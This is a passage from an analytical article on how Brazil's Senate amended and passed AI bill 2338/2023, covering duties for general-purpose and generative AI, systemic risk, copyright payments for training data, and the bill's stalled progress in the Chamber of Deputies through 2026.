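These duties also applied to free and open-source models. Under Article 33, companies that offered a model through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to it, had to cooperate with the other firms in the chain for as long as the service ran. A start-up building a hospital triage tool on such a model would have had a legal basis for asking the provider for help, although regulations could make exceptions.

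Gomes also dropped the commission's special liability rules in favour of the Civil Code and the Consumer Defence Code. He thought these laws had proved adequate for AI already in everyday use. Judges would reverse the burden of proof if the victim was at a serious disadvantage or if the way the system worked made proof too burdensome.

### Amendments to the new duties

Senators began proposing changes to the bill in November 2023, but most of the amendments below came after an earlier version of the report, dated 7 June 2024. The table compares Gomes's response on 18 June with the committee's decision on 5 December, as given in the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill.

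| Amendment | Senator | Proposal | 18 June | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vanderlan Cardoso | Put identifying marks in AI-made content | Accepted | Accepted |
| 14 | Alessandro Vieira | Extend the general-purpose duties to generative AI | Rejected | Accepted |
| 15 | Alessandro Vieira | Hold later developers to all governance duties in law, not just one chapter's | Accepted | Partly accepted |
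| 16 | Alessandro Vieira | Spell out the abbreviation "API" | Accepted | Partly accepted |
| 21 and 26 | Laércio Oliveira; Mecias de Jesus | Delete the definition of generative AI | Rejected | Rejected |
| 36 | Vanderlan Cardoso | Add articles on generative AI | Rejected | Rejected |
| 38 | Izalci Lucas | Adjust the duties to help interoperability and Brazilian innovation | Accepted | Accepted |
| 55 | Fabiano Contarato | Cover firms that train models as non-profits and later become for-profit | Rejected | Rejected |

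Amendment 14 mattered most because the main list of duties in June covered only general-purpose models, although the section's title also named generative AI. A program that could only compose piano music or only clone voices would have escaped those duties. Omitting voice cloning was more serious, given Gomes's concern about fakes. Gomes rejected the amendment in June without giving a reason. It was still missing from the list of accepted amendments on 28 November but appeared there on 3 December, two days before the committee voted.

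Oliveira and Jesus thought the definition of generative AI was broad enough to catch trivial automated decisions. Gomes replied that it followed international practice, citing the OECD, UNESCO and President Biden's executive order on AI. Oliveira and Jesus chose a poor example, because the definition covers content, not decisions. But its phrase "significantly modify" could cover a grammar checker that rewrites whole paragraphs of text, and Gomes himself had listed spelling and grammar correction among the uses that need no specific regulation.

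Lucas argued that the law should regulate applications rather than technology, and his Amendment 40 would have deleted the list of high-risk systems for that reason. But the list consists of applications, such as hiring and medical diagnosis. His argument works better against Article 32, which put duties on a model's developer regardless of how the model was used. The usual reply is that the model itself may be at fault, as it might be with the restaurant's hiring tool.

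### Small changes in July, then a delay

Gomes made modest changes to these rules in *Complementação de Voto*, the supplementary report he read on 4 July. Instructions now had to serve every firm in the chain, including distributors, who pass a system on without developing it. Developers had to keep their technical documentation available to the authority for five years instead of ten. He rejected two further amendments by Viana and Oliveira to the general-purpose duties.

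The committee was due to consider the text on 9 July but postponed it. Senator Marcos Rogério had submitted requests to delay both the debate and the vote. The news site Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and resistance from the right and far right, for the committee's failure to vote. Before the December vote, Brasil de Fato again named CNI, Google and Meta among the opponents.

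Companies and Brazil's federal audit court both urged caution. After examining the AI bills in Congress, the court warned that excessive or premature regulation could hurt innovation, and it favoured flexible rules that could keep pace with the technology. Gomes responded by letting regulators adjust many of the details later, which made the law easier to update but left companies less sure what it would eventually require.

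### November: the systemic-risk filter

The version Gomes read on 28 November made larger concessions. In a second *Complementação de Voto*, he described it as more favourable to innovation and distanced it from Europe's "precautionary" approach, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 criticism of EU regulation. He also said the law was mainly about the use and application of AI, which brought him closer to Lucas's position.

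The main change for general-purpose AI was a new term, "systemic risk". A developer would face specific and additional duties only if its system posed that kind of risk. So when Gomes accepted Amendment 14 the following week, he was extending duties he had already narrowed. This may have made the amendment easier for its opponents to accept, though his reasons are not in the record.

He also turned the preliminary assessment from a legal obligation into a good practice, in partial response to an amendment by Senator Mara Gabrilli that was mostly about health care. This is hard to reconcile with his decision in the same document to reject another senator's amendment to remove the requirement, on the grounds that the assessment was important for sorting systems by risk.

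Another change affected widely used chatbots. Earlier versions let the authorities count large-scale use as a reason to add a system to the high-risk list. Gomes removed this criterion, saying that most AI systems train on large volumes of data and that keeping the criterion could create a heavy regulatory burden. That reason does not support the change, because the June criterion measured how many people a system affected, over what area and for how long, not the volume of its training data.

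The November text also exempted all non-economic use by private individuals. The June version of this exemption did not cover the section on general-purpose and generative AI. With the change, someone who makes a fake video of a neighbour for fun would have no duties under the AI law, though other laws, such as defamation law, might still apply.

The Senate made one prohibition stricter. Any system that makes it possible or easier to produce child sexual abuse material would count as an excessive risk, whatever its developer intended. Taken literally, this could ban a general image generator that someone manages to misuse, so regulators would probably have to read it as requiring effective safeguards.

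### The deal and the December votes

The committee approved the text on the morning of 5 December. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that it did so by a symbolic vote, without a roll call, after the parties reached a deal.

As part of the deal, Gomes removed two passages on information integrity at the opposition's request, according to Brasil de Fato. One had let regulators consider risks to information integrity, freedom of expression and democracy when deciding whether a system was high-risk. A critic quoted by the site thought this further weakened the text but might make little difference, because information integrity remained among the law's foundations. That is probably too optimistic, because although a foundation can help a court interpret the law, a regulator needs a criterion to classify a system as high-risk.

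The full Senate took up the bill on 10 December. Senators had submitted another 45 amendments, and Gomes recommended rejecting all those they had not withdrawn. The Senate adopted the committee's text with one wording change, and four senators recorded votes against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

### What the approved text requires

Article 4 still lists "content" among an AI system's outputs. *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a slide summary by the Câmara dos Deputados of the bill as it reached the Chamber, sets out the main obligations.

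Under Article 12, a company "may" carry out a preliminary assessment before its system goes on the market, but the assessment is mandatory for generative AI. A chatbot's developer must therefore assess its product. The maker of a hiring program can skip this step, though the program is still subject to the high-risk duties.

If a generative system poses a systemic risk, its developer must also describe the model, document the risks and summarize the training data. Batista quotes Article 4, item XXX, which defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system "with significant impact" on individual and social fundamental rights. This wording has at least two problems.

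The word "and" could mean that a system must be both general-purpose and generative. The voice-cloning program would then again not be covered, because it has only one purpose. Reading the phrase to cover systems in either category fits Amendment 14 better, but a company facing a fine would surely argue for the narrow reading.

The definition also has no numerical threshold or list of examples for a "significant" impact. The developer first judges this in its own assessment, and the competent authority can review the classification. The June text had named the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) as coordinator of a system that also includes sector regulators.

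The EU's AI Act gives companies a clearer starting point. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models too. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, whereas in Brazil it has to predict the effects on people's rights. But computing is only a rough guide to danger, and better training methods let later models do more with less of it. In June, Gomes rejected Efraim Filho's Amendment 41, which proposed a computing limit, on the grounds that a law that relied on technical specifications would become obsolete. Gomes's report gives the proposed limit as 10 floating-point operations per second, which is so low that an exponent is very likely missing. Filho asked to withdraw the amendment the same day.

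The approved text also requires developers to identify synthetic content. Under the June version, the system had to put an identifier in its output, as far as the technology allowed, so that others could check the content's authenticity, origin or later changes. The definition of synthetic content covered text as well as images, audio and video. The identifier did not have to be visible to people, and identifiers in text are especially easy to lose because anyone can retype or paraphrase a paragraph. The June version put this rule in the section on high-risk systems, which might have let a company argue that it did not apply to an ordinary image generator. The Chamber's summary lists the rule under generative AI.

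Companies that break the law risk a warning, a fine, or an order to suspend or stop processing data. The law does not apply to systems used only for national defence or to research and testing before release.

### Paying for training data

The commission's 2022 draft dealt with copyright mainly through an exception for text and data mining. The Senate added duties towards authors and artists. Under the approved text, AI companies must disclose the protected content they use and pay rights holders, who can forbid the use of their works.

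The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat argued the artists' case at a committee hearing on 3 July, along with the heads of associations for children's authors and dubbing professionals. The next day, Gomes rejected eight amendments that would have removed, changed or added to the copyright rules. He said that protecting the creative industry encouraged responsible innovation.

He made some allowance for how hard these rules would be to apply. In June he accepted an amendment that limited the copyright duties to developers, so a hospital using a chatbot would not have to pay the writers whose books were used to train it. The July version added a supervised trial in which regulators could test methods of disclosure and payment. The trial seems sensible, because a language model may learn from millions of works and there is no agreed way to measure what each contributed. Another problem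 is that a developer cannot simply delete a novelist's books from a finished model if she forbids their use only after training has ended.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

On 17 March 2025, the Senate sent the bill to the Chamber, where a special committee was to examine it. The houses had hoped to avoid a conflict. At the April 2024 meeting, Deputy Orlando Silva said he wanted both houses to agree on the Senate's text. He looked to Luisa Canziani, who had handled Bill 21/2020 in the Chamber, to help build a common position there.

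Outside groups proposed changes to the bill in 2025. Batista wanted three more definitions in Article 4. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, asked the Chamber to rewrite Article 12 on the preliminary assessment. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) wanted safeguards, including due process, for the military systems that the bill exempts. The exemption covers only systems developed and used exclusively for defence, so it probably would not cover a commercial chatbot used by an army.

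More than a year after the bill arrived, the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, still had not finished his report. In June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026) reported on 9 June, in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, that Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first. He has a practical reason to seek one, because under the constitution, if the deputies amend the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which decides whether to keep their changes.

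Deputies were also working on training data in a separate bill. In August 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved Bill 6706/25, which would apply the data rules in Brazil's internet law to data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*.

Ribeiro was still the rapporteur for Bill 2338/2023 on 25 August 2026, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). He said Brazil could not miss the chance to take a leading role in the new digital economy.
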